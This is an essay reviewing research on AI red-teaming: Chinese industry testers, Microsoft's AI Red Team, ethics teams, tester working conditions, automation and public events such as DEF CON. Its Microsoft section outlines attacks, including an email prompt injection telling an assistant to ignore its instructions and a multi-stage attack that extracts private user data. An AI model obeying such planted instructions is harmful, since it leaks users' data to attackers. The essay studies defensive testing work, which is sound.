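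Ren and colleagues also describe managers steering women toward the worst material. The woman at the shopping platform said that when she joined, most of the people testing for AI-generated pornography were men. Some were uncomfortable and moved to other work or resigned, including a senior colleague who told her the images were affecting his sex life. Managers thought the work was bad for the men's health and that women were more "stable" and less likely to quit. Women gradually took over all the pornography testing, and new female recruits went straight to it. She added that people felt uneasy when a man presented such images in a meeting but were much more relaxed when a woman did, so the arrangement came to seem natural.

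She was one of two women among the 17 interviewees, and the only interviewee to describe this change. We would need staffing records or more interviews to learn whether other companies do the same. But she describes specifically how it happened without an announced policy, and a company could check its own staffing for the pattern in an hour. Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, a problem researchers have studied more among content moderators.

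Some of the study's most striking evidence comes from two people, the shopping-platform employee and the 28-year-old contractor. They supplied the "second least" remark, the account of women and pornography, the story of the boss who wanted the blue team to win, and the figure of six juniors against seventeen seniors. If either was exaggerating or had an unusual employer, the paper would lose some of this evidence.

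### How much of this is specific to China?

The finding about keyword lists is probably the least likely to apply outside China, because Chinese regulators have encouraged companies to use them. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025, after Ren and colleagues had done their interviews. Its suggested methods include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which companies should update every week. Earlier requirements, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also had a section on keyword libraries.

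But the standard recommends much more than checking keywords. It suggests at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to revealing trade secrets. It also suggests 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so that a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. Chinese law may explain why the keyword lists exist, but it doesn't explain why some teams checked only keywords.

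A frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, also tests for dangers that a virtual fitting room doesn't raise, such as help with biological weapons. It has more money as well. The shopping-platform employee thought that leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could devote staff and computing power to security, while companies trying to catch up mostly wanted to avoid mistakes and keep their traffic. She was judging those companies from outside. If she was right, the study probably describes the many firms that build products on someone else's model better than it describes the laboratories that supply those models.

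Late testing, however, does not depend on Chinese law, and frontier laboratories also have launch dates and rivals. An outsider could find out whether they have the same problem by asking when the red team first got access to a model, how many people were on the team, and how often the company changed the model because of their findings. There is also separate evidence from release decisions at those laboratories. Microsoft's writing about itself is the most detailed material from a large Western company on the daily work of red teams.

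### Microsoft's account of its own red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., January 2025), written by 26 Microsoft employees, describes the work of the company's AI Red Team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and ways of fooling older machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to the trade publication SC World, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants.

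The team plans an operation by first asking what harm could come to people in the real world, given what the system can do and where people will use it, and then working out how an attacker might cause that harm. This lets testers skip pointless tests. For example, some large models can read instructions written in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, but there is no need to test a small model with base64 if it can't read it. The Chinese testers, by contrast, started from a list of words they had been given.

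For each problem, the team records the system, the actor it is imitating, the method, the weakness and the impact. Suppose an AI assistant summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, the weakness is that the model can't reliably tell its instructions from the email it is reading, and the impact depends on what happens if the user clicks. The actor can also be a user who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user gets harmful content by accident than when an attacker extracts the same content on purpose. In one exercise, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while pretending to be grieving or thinking about self-harm.

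Some of the attacks went through several stages. In one, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data and got the system to reveal the names of its internal functions. Then they planted instructions in material the system would read, which made it write a script using those functions. They ran the script and extracted private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand, but for larger jobs the team built PyRIT, software that generates attacks and scores the answers, and released it for anyone to use. Microsoft's testers rely on it heavily, whereas most of Ren's interviewees distrusted the tools they had, so a company that can write its own tools has an advantage.

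Microsoft also separates the roles that several Chinese teams combined. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This should make it easier for testers to report a flaw that nobody knows how to repair. But the red team's part ends when it hands over its findings, so its paper can include little about what happened next. Only one of the paper's five case studies includes a repair, and it involved a conventional software flaw. The testers found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a malicious file to reach internal systems. The fix, also conventional, was to update the component and cut it off from the network.

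The case study on gender bias also leaves out the overall results. Testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labeled the genders by hand. The paper shows four of the images but gives no totals.

An account like this is good evidence about methods, because other testers can download PyRIT and try the attacks. It is also useful when the writers admit something awkward, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues write that most models are cheap to jailbreak (trick into breaking their own safety rules). Their final lesson, that the work of securing AI will never be complete, is true as far as anyone knows, but it also helps a company explain its next failure.

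Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figures for findings that product teams left unfixed or for launches that Microsoft delayed, so we can't tell from their account how often the red team gets its way. Nobody in the paper has a boss who wants the blue team to win, but employees would hardly write that in a paper with their names and their company's on it, so we can't conclude anything from its absence. In Ren's study, anonymous interviewees can complain freely, but the study doesn't show how many exercises went smoothly. An outside researcher with access to Microsoft's findings and the product teams' replies could settle much of this.

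Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has more recent numbers. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. The technology news site DIGIT gave the 2024 figure as 67, which is consistent with that increase. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods don't match exactly, but if an operation still covers slightly more than one product, the red team attacked roughly one in twenty of the products and features reviewed. The real share of products may be higher, since some of the 2,500 will be features of the same product. Microsoft reserves the central team for new and high-impact technology, and product teams assess risks themselves. Most of its AI features therefore reach the public without the kind of attack that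 the 2025 paper describes, so it matters a lot who decides which ones count as high-impact.

### What ethics teams had already run into

Before companies had sizable AI red teams, some hired people to work on AI ethics, which usually meant checking products for unfairness and other harms. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had done this work. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. Four of those who agreed would not be recorded. One of the four researchers who wrote the paper worked at Google.

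Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money, and their priority was the launch. An interviewee whom the researchers call Sam said that nobody was hostile, but teams would tell her they had to get to launch. Ethics staff often saw a product only at the end, after the developers had trained the model, so the lateness that Ren and colleagues found in 2025 among red-teamers in China is not limited to that country or to red-teaming. Suggestions were received much better when someone had asked for them at the design stage.

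Metrics were a second obstacle because companies judged teams by a few main figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and required strong evidence for any change that might lower them. One doctoral student, interning at a company that made its money by keeping people engaged, had to show that harm linked to the platform would cost more than slowing the platform down, and he never saw anyone do so. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer.

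Companies also reorganized often. The same student had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on personal contacts, and with each reorganization they lost allies they had spent months winning over.

Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, meaning that what product teams did was disconnected from the companies' public principles. Some of their best evidence came from outside the ethics teams. A director at a large company told them that fairness problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of it for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.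 That is a tiny sample of acquaintances, but it is hard to see how a team can influence products if the people in charge of them don't know it exists.

Speaking up could be risky. A man the researchers call Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower one day, without any protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Microsoft now says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

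Red-teamers can demonstrate a problem, which the ethics staff usually could not. The intern could not prove that a platform would cause harm in the future, but a tester can show a manager the harmful answer on a screen. This probably helps in some companies. It did not help the contractor with the weather software, who showed his client exactly what an intruder could do and was told to stop. Managers can accept that a problem is real and still not want to pay to fix it.

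Many of Ali's interviewees therefore hoped for regulation, ideally with fines, and for clear standards, so that they would not have to settle hard questions on their own. But they worried that the rules would suit some companies badly. Regulation may also lead companies to do only the minimum. The shopping-platform employee in China had regulators, and her company used them to work out how little it could do. A few companies already required an impact assessment at the start of each project, and a committee had to approve any project assessed as sensitive. Most interviewees who had worked under this arrangement liked it. Several others suggested privacy and security checks as a model, because product teams could not skip those when short of time.

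## Who does the testing, and under what conditions?

Microsoft's central red team consists of salaried professionals, but many people who test AI systems have looser ties to the companies that make them. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) sort testers by pay, expertise and relationship to the organizer. The testers range from contracted security analysts and doctors to unpaid members of the public. These arrangements help determine which harms testers look for and whether outsiders hear about them.

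### Employees and contractors

Employees usually join a red-team exercise because a manager asks them to. Some belong to dedicated teams, but others come from legal or from trust-and-safety departments, which deal with abuse on a platform. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper about attacking models through invented characters, describes participating policy analysts and product managers who may know little about adversarial prompting. All of these employees are salaried, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, or to raise concerns publicly without breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The work they publish, like the 2025 paper by Microsoft's team, comes out under the company's name.

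Employees tend to notice harms they have experienced themselves or learned about at work. A company whose engineers have similar backgrounds may rely on its minority staff for other perspectives. In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed for a living, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). One red-teamer told them "you don't want a team full of white guys testing the feature", but added that repeatedly seeing offensive material about yourself can have a long-term effect. Managers can also assign the worst material by group, as the Chinese shopping platform did when it assigned pornography to women.

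Companies buy further testing from outsourcing firms, often overseas, which pay by the hour or by the task and give their workers guidelines to follow. These workers have less job security and fewer legal protections than the client's own staff. One person interviewed for *AURA* said the well-being sessions at work "are not for vendors". Contractors can rarely publish anything because non-disclosure agreements typically cover the flaws they find. The guidelines also limit what they look for. A worker in another country may well recognize a scam or an insult that an American engineer would miss, but the company won't learn about it if the reporting form has no place for it.

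### Crowd workers and invited specialists

Crowd workers choose small paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They often start with little expertise and depend on the organizer for any warnings or support. Anthropic's well-known early exercise used several hundred crowd workers, but researchers more often use people with relevant knowledge. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts published exercises by type of tester, listing nine that used subject experts and two that used crowd workers.

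For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, mostly from trust and safety and cybersecurity. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies compensate such testers with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights" (API credits allow free use of the company's models). OpenAI's 2024 account of its outside red-teaming stresses fair compensation, so the terms may vary by project or have improved. Confidentiality doesn't always stop testers from describing the work. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024 that red-teaming takes "a deep emotional toll", and described a violent image they expected to remember for far too long.

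Specialists are good at finding harms in their own field. Medical professionals who helped test healthcare AI systems have found clinical risks that technical teams overlooked. OpenAI's group was probably better at finding risks of abuse and hacking than problems that might arise in a classroom.

Some people qualify as testers because they are targets of the harm being tested. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities. Employers and others often look down on graduates of these universities, which have a derogatory name, *jibangdae*. The participants tried to make language models express the stereotype, drawing on their own experiences of discrimination. They each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour.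 They felt some pride in protecting other people, but also reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group.

The researchers took more care than most employers would. They warned applicants about the content, gave them a trauma questionnaire, and turned away seven whose answers suggested that the work might harm them. The negative effects appeared after a single session, even among people who had passed this screening. All 20 participants did the task, so there was no comparison group to separate the effect of red-teaming from that of spending two hours thinking about discrimination.

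### Enthusiasts

People who attack chatbots for fun are self-selected. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a game designer, and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. A few red-teamed professionally, but most did it in their own time and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

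Most participants enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described spending an hour or two in a trance of trial and error over something he hadn't meant to try. Many also worried about the technology. One published jailbreaks because he didn't want people to believe that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had powerful AI under control. Others liked the attention, including one whose ChatGPT joke reached 100,000 people. One participant said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

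The enthusiasts published freely on Twitter, Reddit and Discord. Members of professional red teams copied techniques from these posts, so the companies benefited from work they had not paid for. But the enthusiasts chose targets that made a good challenge, such as getting a recipe for methamphetamine or a method of raising the dead. One of them said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things." Others did worry about bias, but no one assigned them the dull or upsetting topics.

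Only two of the 28 interviewees described themselves as female. Of the twelve practitioners Inie and colleagues approached who weren't men, eight declined to be interviewed. The researchers suggest that women tend to be less interested in tinkering with technology, which might explain why they found few women to ask, but not why those eight declined.

The researchers mostly avoided counting how many people held each view, because they wanted to describe the activity rather than measure it. The interviews took place over a few weeks when jailbreaking was a novelty and formal red teams for language models barely existed. They are good evidence of why people started, but not of who has kept going since, or of how organized public events, which recruit a wider range of people, change who takes part.

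### The comparison with content moderation

In an essay published in 2024 and revised in January 2026, Gillespie and colleagues see these arrangements settling into a pattern familiar from content moderation. They argue that companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful, or why their own staff should decide. They note that the industry talks about red-teaming as a verb, which leaves out the people who do it, and they expect companies to outsource more of the work, as social media companies did. They also point out that content moderators developed post-traumatic stress and sued their employers before most platforms offered real support.

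The essay reports no fieldwork, so its argument depends on how similar the two jobs are. They are very similar in several ways. Both involve reading about abuse and violence, both use contract workers, and both have confidentiality agreements that make it hard to complain. Four of the nine red-teamers who answered the *AURA* survey also moderated content and labeled data.

The organizers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it. Content moderators have avoided company counselors because they feared their employer would find out what they said. But low use isn't evidence of hidden distress either, so organizers who wanted to know how the exercise affected participants would have to ask them some weeks later.

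Red-teamers are less comparable to content moderators in their hours. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Among all 67 respondents, most of them moderators, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Red-teamers also usually have more say over what to try next, while moderators work through a queue that users keep filling. Moderators see real victims, whereas the worst output red-teamers see is mostly synthetic, although a generated image can still be horrible to look at. Many red-teamers, like the contractors in China who broke into weather software, see nothing upsetting at all.

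The comparison with content moderators fits outsourced testers of offensive content best and well-paid specialists in software security or biology badly. Red-teamers' working conditions could become more like moderators'. In 2023 red-teaming was hardly a full-time job, which Zhang and colleagues give as a possible reason for red-teamers' shorter hours. The essay's case would be much stronger if a survey today found outsourced red-teamers working moderators' hours for moderators' pay.

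Gillespie and colleagues also complain that much red-teaming is about "ungrounded, existential risks" instead of present harms. That complaint depends on a judgment about how likely the larger dangers are, not on the history of moderation, so a reader can accept everything they say about labor and still disagree.

### The strain of playing a villain

Red-teaming could also be harder on people than moderation. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that helping to produce harmful material can affect people differently from only viewing it. They call the repeated work of playing a malicious role in conversation with a model "interactional labor." They see a risk of moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people act against their own moral beliefs. One person interviewed for *AURA* had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there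 talk, then go over it with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves.

Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from other settings. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of distress. Red-teamers don't kill anyone, so Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got an answer wrong. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The effect was smaller but still present when she communicated only by text.

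This experiment is the closest parallel because it shows that people can react to harming something they know is artificial. But a stressful half hour in a laboratory is much less serious than lasting injury. The virtual woman also responded to the shocks, so the experiment is more relevant to a tester who spends a morning bullying a chatbot that is playing a child than to one who asks for a phishing email and has no victim to watch.

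Pendse and colleagues match each part of the work to a profession with a similar strain and adapt its safeguards.

| What the red-teamer does | Similar profession | What people in it do | Proposal for red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a malicious role | Actors | "De-role", or deliberately step out of character, and debrief with others | Use a separate profile or chat app for red-teaming, and set aside time to talk afterwards |
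| Imagines how people could get hurt | Therapists | Keep a varied caseload | Give each tester a range of projects |
| Records the harmful output | Conflict photographers | Learn their own warning signs and limit exposure | Do the same, with current or former testers on staff to spot distress |
| Reviews such output repeatedly | Content moderators | Shrink images, mute sound, talk to colleagues | Pay current and former content moderators to support testers, and tell testers which fixes came from their work |

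They also suggest a professional body that spans companies, like the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. This body could bargain for debriefing time and help contractors get health insurance. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the flaws that testers find but may not cover how they feel about the work, so testers from rival companies could perhaps debrief together.

Pendse and colleagues did not test any of these safeguards on red-teamers, and the evidence from moderators is mixed. They cite a study by Spence and colleagues, which found that moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This may be because people seek counseling when they already feel bad.

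The strain itself has hardly been measured either. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, citing *AURA* and press accounts. In the *AURA* survey, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale across all 67 respondents, only nine of whom red-teamed. Zhang and colleagues later held workshops with 14 people to check their findings, and moral injury was among the three problems that participants were least inclined to accept as accurate. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the participants were mainly moderators, data annotators and content designers. Anthropic did measure its crowd workers' well-being and found that they felt positive about the task.

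Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the Gillespie essay, *AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us* and the 2025 article on automation, so the agreement among them does not represent four independent opinions.

A fairly simple study could test the mechanism by having some testers write malicious prompts and read the answers, while others only read the same answers. If Pendse and colleagues are right, the first group should feel worse, and some of the difference should last.

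### Does automation reduce the burden?

Many researchers hope that programs will take over the unpleasant part of red-teaming. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 article, give three arguments for automation: it saves money and time, exposes fewer people to harmful material, and lets a company test many more systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of its challenges, though people sometimes did better on those that called for creativity.

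Gillespie and colleagues answer that automation may hide the remaining workers and take money away from their support. Their 2025 article cites social media moderation as a precedent. When companies automated it, they expected moderators to work faster without more help, and people had to check the harmless posts that the software wrongly flagged. The same could happen in red-teaming. Suppose a tester writes 50 prompts a day and reads 50 answers, most of them polite refusals. A program sends 10,000 prompts and flags 500 answers as harmful. If the tester checks one flagged answer in five, she now reads 100, nearly all of them nasty. Pendse and colleagues add that people may be left with only the most extreme material, which automated tools can't yet produce.

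But their theory also supports automation. If the worst part is having to think up the abuse, a program that generates it should help, even if a person still reads the results. One red-teamer in *AURA* worked from a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." A simpler change had a similar effect in *PersonaTeaming*, where practitioners felt more distance from the material when they wrote about a malicious character in the third person than when they spoke as that character.

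Automation also still needs people at the start. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that experts in each field have to write the first attacks for a tool to learn from. That could take a few people a few weeks, which is much less work than keeping a permanent team. Gillespie and colleagues go further and reject the idea that automation will soon replace this labor, because judgments about harm are contentious and keep changing. They may be right about the hardest cases. Most of the workers in *AURA* who discussed automation agreed, but they were speaking in 2023, and some thought that automated methods didn't apply to red-teaming generative AI at all. Microsoft and others now use such tools routinely.

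By 2026 some researchers were treating this as a design problem. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli et al., 2026) proposed a workshop on tools such as scenario libraries and ways of checking automated judgments against those of experts. One of the workshop's organizers, Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj, also co-wrote Microsoft's account of its red team.

Neither side has published how many hours people spent on harmful material before and after a company automated, how bad the material was, or who employed them. These data would settle the argument. The employer matters because a company could truthfully report that automation had spared its staff even if the hours spent on this material had risen at an outsourcing firm.

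## What happens when the public is invited to test?

Companies choose most of the people who test their models, including employees, workers hired through contractors and invited specialists. Since 2023, nonprofits and governments have also run events where the public can attack the models. These events have shown thousands of people how chatbots fail, but it is much less clear that they have given participants any say over what companies build or repair.

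### The challenge at DEF CON

The best-known event is the Generative AI Red Team challenge, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. The White House had announced it in May. AI Village, a group affiliated with the conference, organized it with two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The language models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

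More than 2,200 people took part over two and a half days, including college students, community advocates, security professionals and policymakers. Friedler, Singh and colleagues recall in their October 2023 policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, that the room was always full and the lines were often long. Each person got 50 minutes with the models, and some came back for more.

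The organizers ran it as a capture-the-flag contest, a format from computer security in which players score points by solving set problems. They wrote 21 challenges in advance. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Others were to make it claim a qualification it didn't have, such as being a licensed therapist, or assert that some group of people was less valuable than others. The organizers had to explain that "valuable" in this last challenge could mean general importance, moral worth or deserving human rights. Players could use jailbreaks or ordinary questions that might lead an unsuspecting user into trouble.

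Every challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000, and over 1,000 of those succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real flaw. That share doesn't measure how often the models failed, because players presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked.

The results became public in 2024, when the organizers published a transparency report and Humane Intelligence posted a dataset of conversations that had produced harmful content, in a version dated June 7. By then, many of the failures in the dataset were probably from models that few people still used. The data was then used in a bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, follows the results as far as this program but does not establish what the eight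 companies did with them.

### What the observers concluded

Researchers from Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, watched the event with colleagues from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. They were sympathetic observers, since the Alliance was a community partner of the event. A week later, in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) praised the event for opening a professional activity to amateurs but doubted that enthusiasm for red-teaming would lead to accountability. Nearly every conversation they heard among the experts was about what AI red-teaming included. During the closing remarks, people discussed whether the exercise should be called red-teaming at all.

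There was good reason to doubt the name, because the organizers had fixed the 21 challenges beforehand. Players could find new ways to cause a known failure but could not report a kind of failure that nobody had listed.

In their brief, Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works best on flaws that everyone can recognize, such as a model revealing a credit card number. People are less likely to agree on whether an answer was fair, so for such questions they recommend other methods, including impact assessments (studies of whom a system may affect and how), outside audits and public consultation. They also warn against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval, since testers can judge a system only on the tests they ran. Outside testers need full access to the system, and the company should have staff and money ready for repairs before testing begins.

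The brief recommends clearly defined flaws and a broad, open process, because outsiders may find failures that nobody expected. These are hard to combine, since the more precisely organizers define the flaws, the less room they leave for unexpected findings. The DEF CON organizers chose precise definitions, which made thousands of submissions quick to judge. A later event could split the time, with half an hour for set challenges and the rest for whatever worries the participant.

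### How practitioners explain their work

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* places the Las Vegas event in a wider context. Singh and colleagues observed three public events and interviewed 26 people who had organized, carried out or joined red-team exercises. Most of the interviews they quote took place in the second half of 2023, when many companies were still working out what an AI red team was. The paper uses pseudonyms for nearly all the interviewees. Some of the researchers belonged to the Alliance, which had helped host the DEF CON event.

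Many practitioners turned to red-teaming because they lacked better tools. "Jasmine", who worked on AI safety in industry, said it made up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models. People can ask a chatbot anything, for purposes its developers never considered, and no benchmark can cover it all. Developers also don't fully know what was in the training data. Another interviewee, "Paras", compared red-teaming to a rapid Covid test, where a positive result very likely means you have a problem but a negative one doesn't mean you are free of it. He said nobody used a red team to prove that a system was safe.

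They disagreed about what counted as red-teaming. "Will", a security professional, said his job as a red-teamer had been to tell an organization that it needed a risk assessment, and that attacking models was a different activity. He thought much of the new AI work was routine checking that companies should have done before release. "Sam", who worked on responsible AI, disliked calling content tests red-teaming because it made the company's own users sound like the enemy. Singh and colleagues use the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary-work" for arguments like these, in which professionals distinguish their own practice from similar ones. The outcome matters for public events because, if a red team's job is to examine how an organization works, participants can't do it from a chat window in 50 minutes.

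Most interviewees wanted red-teaming to happen before release but after other checks, when the product's purpose was clear. Jasmine's team did it only for major releases because it was slow and expensive. The testers in Ren and colleagues' Chinese study complained of arriving too late. Both views make sense, because as a product nears completion, testers learn more about how people will use it, but managers become less willing to change it. "David", an expert in auditing algorithms, thought even a good test before release missed the most important evidence. He said people trying to break a product don't behave like people using it, so someone should also study real users after release. Community events are easier to organize once a model is out, so the public usually comes in after the main design decisions.

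Practitioners looked for testers who understood AI, who knew a particular field, or who knew from their own lives what a community would find offensive or false. "Zhì", an expert on AI governance, thought companies were undervaluing the first group. He said some were using "literally people you pick off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. But "Grace", an auditing expert, said that because anyone can use a chatbot, specialists like her were often less representative of its users than other people. They may both be right, because a company needs people who understand AI to find subtle security holes, but a broader range of people to learn how the public will use its product.

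How organizers brief testers shapes what they find. "Emily", an industry practitioner who helped run a public competition, kept the instructions loose, hoping people would report harms her team hadn't considered. Loose instructions can also produce lazy work. Some of the crowd workers in Anthropic's early exercise filled in a template asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Paras valued giving testers a list because it made sure they covered known problems, but he had noticed that they tended to stick to it, even when told to look further.

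### Experimental publics

These practical choices reflect a century-old argument about democracy. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to govern directly. They could support or oppose the people in charge, but experts would have to do most of the work of governing. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who never hear from the public about its needs will end up serving the few. He thought citizens didn't have to do the research themselves, but they had to be able to judge what it meant for their common concerns.

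Some people in AI hold views close to Lippmann's. "Samantha", an AI risk specialist who helped organize a public event, told Singh and colleagues that the public didn't need to be involved in the details of design. "They don't care; they just want to be protected," she said.

Researchers who followed the DEF CON event have built on Dewey's side of the argument and describe the people at such events as "experimental publics." These are temporary groups that form around an organized test of a technology when its effects are uncertain and nobody has settled who has the authority to judge it. The concept draws on Dewey's view that there are many publics, each made up of people who organize to deal with a common problem. It also draws on his view of democracy as a continuing experiment, in which people revise policies after living with the results.

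On this account, a public test can produce two kinds of feedback. Developers can turn one kind into data, scores or rules for the next model. The other is discussion, in which people compare experiences and ask whether the companies are using their power properly. The DEF CON contest was designed mainly for the first kind, though plenty of discussion went on around it.

Dewey's publics organize themselves, which makes it hard to call the DEF CON participants a public. Nonprofits designed the exercise, companies supplied the models, and participants lined up to take part. They could still be a public in Dewey's sense if they had some control over what happened.

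Participants had no control over the categories, since the organizers had written all 21 challenges. They did better on data in one respect, because the organizers published the harmful conversations and the companies couldn't keep them to themselves. But "Zuri", a community college student who took part, worried that people might give away valuable information without knowing it. She said the companies would look to outsiders as though they were listening to communities, while inside "they're just harvesting data."

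Participants had no formal power over repairs. Even paid testers often had little idea what happened to their work. David took part in one exercise and learned that the developers might use his team's prompts to update safety filters, and perhaps revise the content policy, but he never found out whether they did either. A volunteer who tested for 50 minutes has even less standing to ask how the results were used.

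In the 1980s, governments and newspapers mostly treated computer hackers as criminals. By the late 1990s, some hackers were publishing software flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which put pressure on companies to fix them. In 1998, the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about security. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. Unlike the DEF CON players, the hackers could choose their own targets and embarrass a company without its consent.

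People who test AI models without permission take a legal risk. Singh and colleagues write that in the United States, the law does not protect researchers who do this in good faith, and a company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. An official event removes most of that risk, but participants have to accept the organizers' rules.

### From election officials to faith leaders

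Later exercises mostly had fewer people and narrower aims. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects had state and local election officials, along with experts on AI and elections, ask five leading models questions about elections. The participants saw all five answers to each prompt and rated them for bias, accuracy, completeness and harm. Unlike most visitors to DEF CON, they were asking about a subject they worked on and could tell when an answer was wrong.

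The next month SeedAI and a local organization, Black Tech Street, held an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They called it purple-teaming because it mixed red-team attacks with cooperative work on useful tasks. In one exercise participants used a model to plan the launch of a business. One person asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that disappeared under an artificial lake, and the model couldn't answer. A participant who chose the name "Whistledown" said the event worked less well for people new to the technology, who made up most of the room, and compared teaching them so much at once to trying "to give caviar to a baby".

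Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose that governments run public red-teaming as a regular service with outside partners. They argue that most people who can do this work at scale are employed by AI laboratories. Smaller firms that build products on the laboratories' models may be unable to test them, or may simply trust that the models are safe. A public exercise could test those firms' products too.

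Humane Intelligence, one of the DEF CON organizers, helped run three trials in late 2024. The first was an online contest with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant invent facts or absurd itineraries, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers do little harm, but people can easily agree on whether a chatbot has revealed one. The scenarios also tested models in particular jobs, which most of the DEF CON challenges did not.

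The second trial took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, with a red team drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the first. Four companies or other owners submitted models or office software. The testers looked for six categories of risk from a NIST framework and judged whether the framework was useful for red-teaming. This gave them some influence over the categories, but only as reviewers of an existing list. Choosing from the top scorers probably produced a more skilled team, but it also favored people who were good at the earlier contest over people who might notice different problems. The paper presents the exercise as a model of public red-teaming but does not name the US government body that was a partner in it.

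Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the third trial across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Participants looked for bias that would show up in their own language and culture. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results supplied data for new benchmarks and showed where more work was needed, which the Singapore government is now pursuing. This is their paper's clearest example of public testing leading to change, though it changed the government's tests and research plans, not a company's product.

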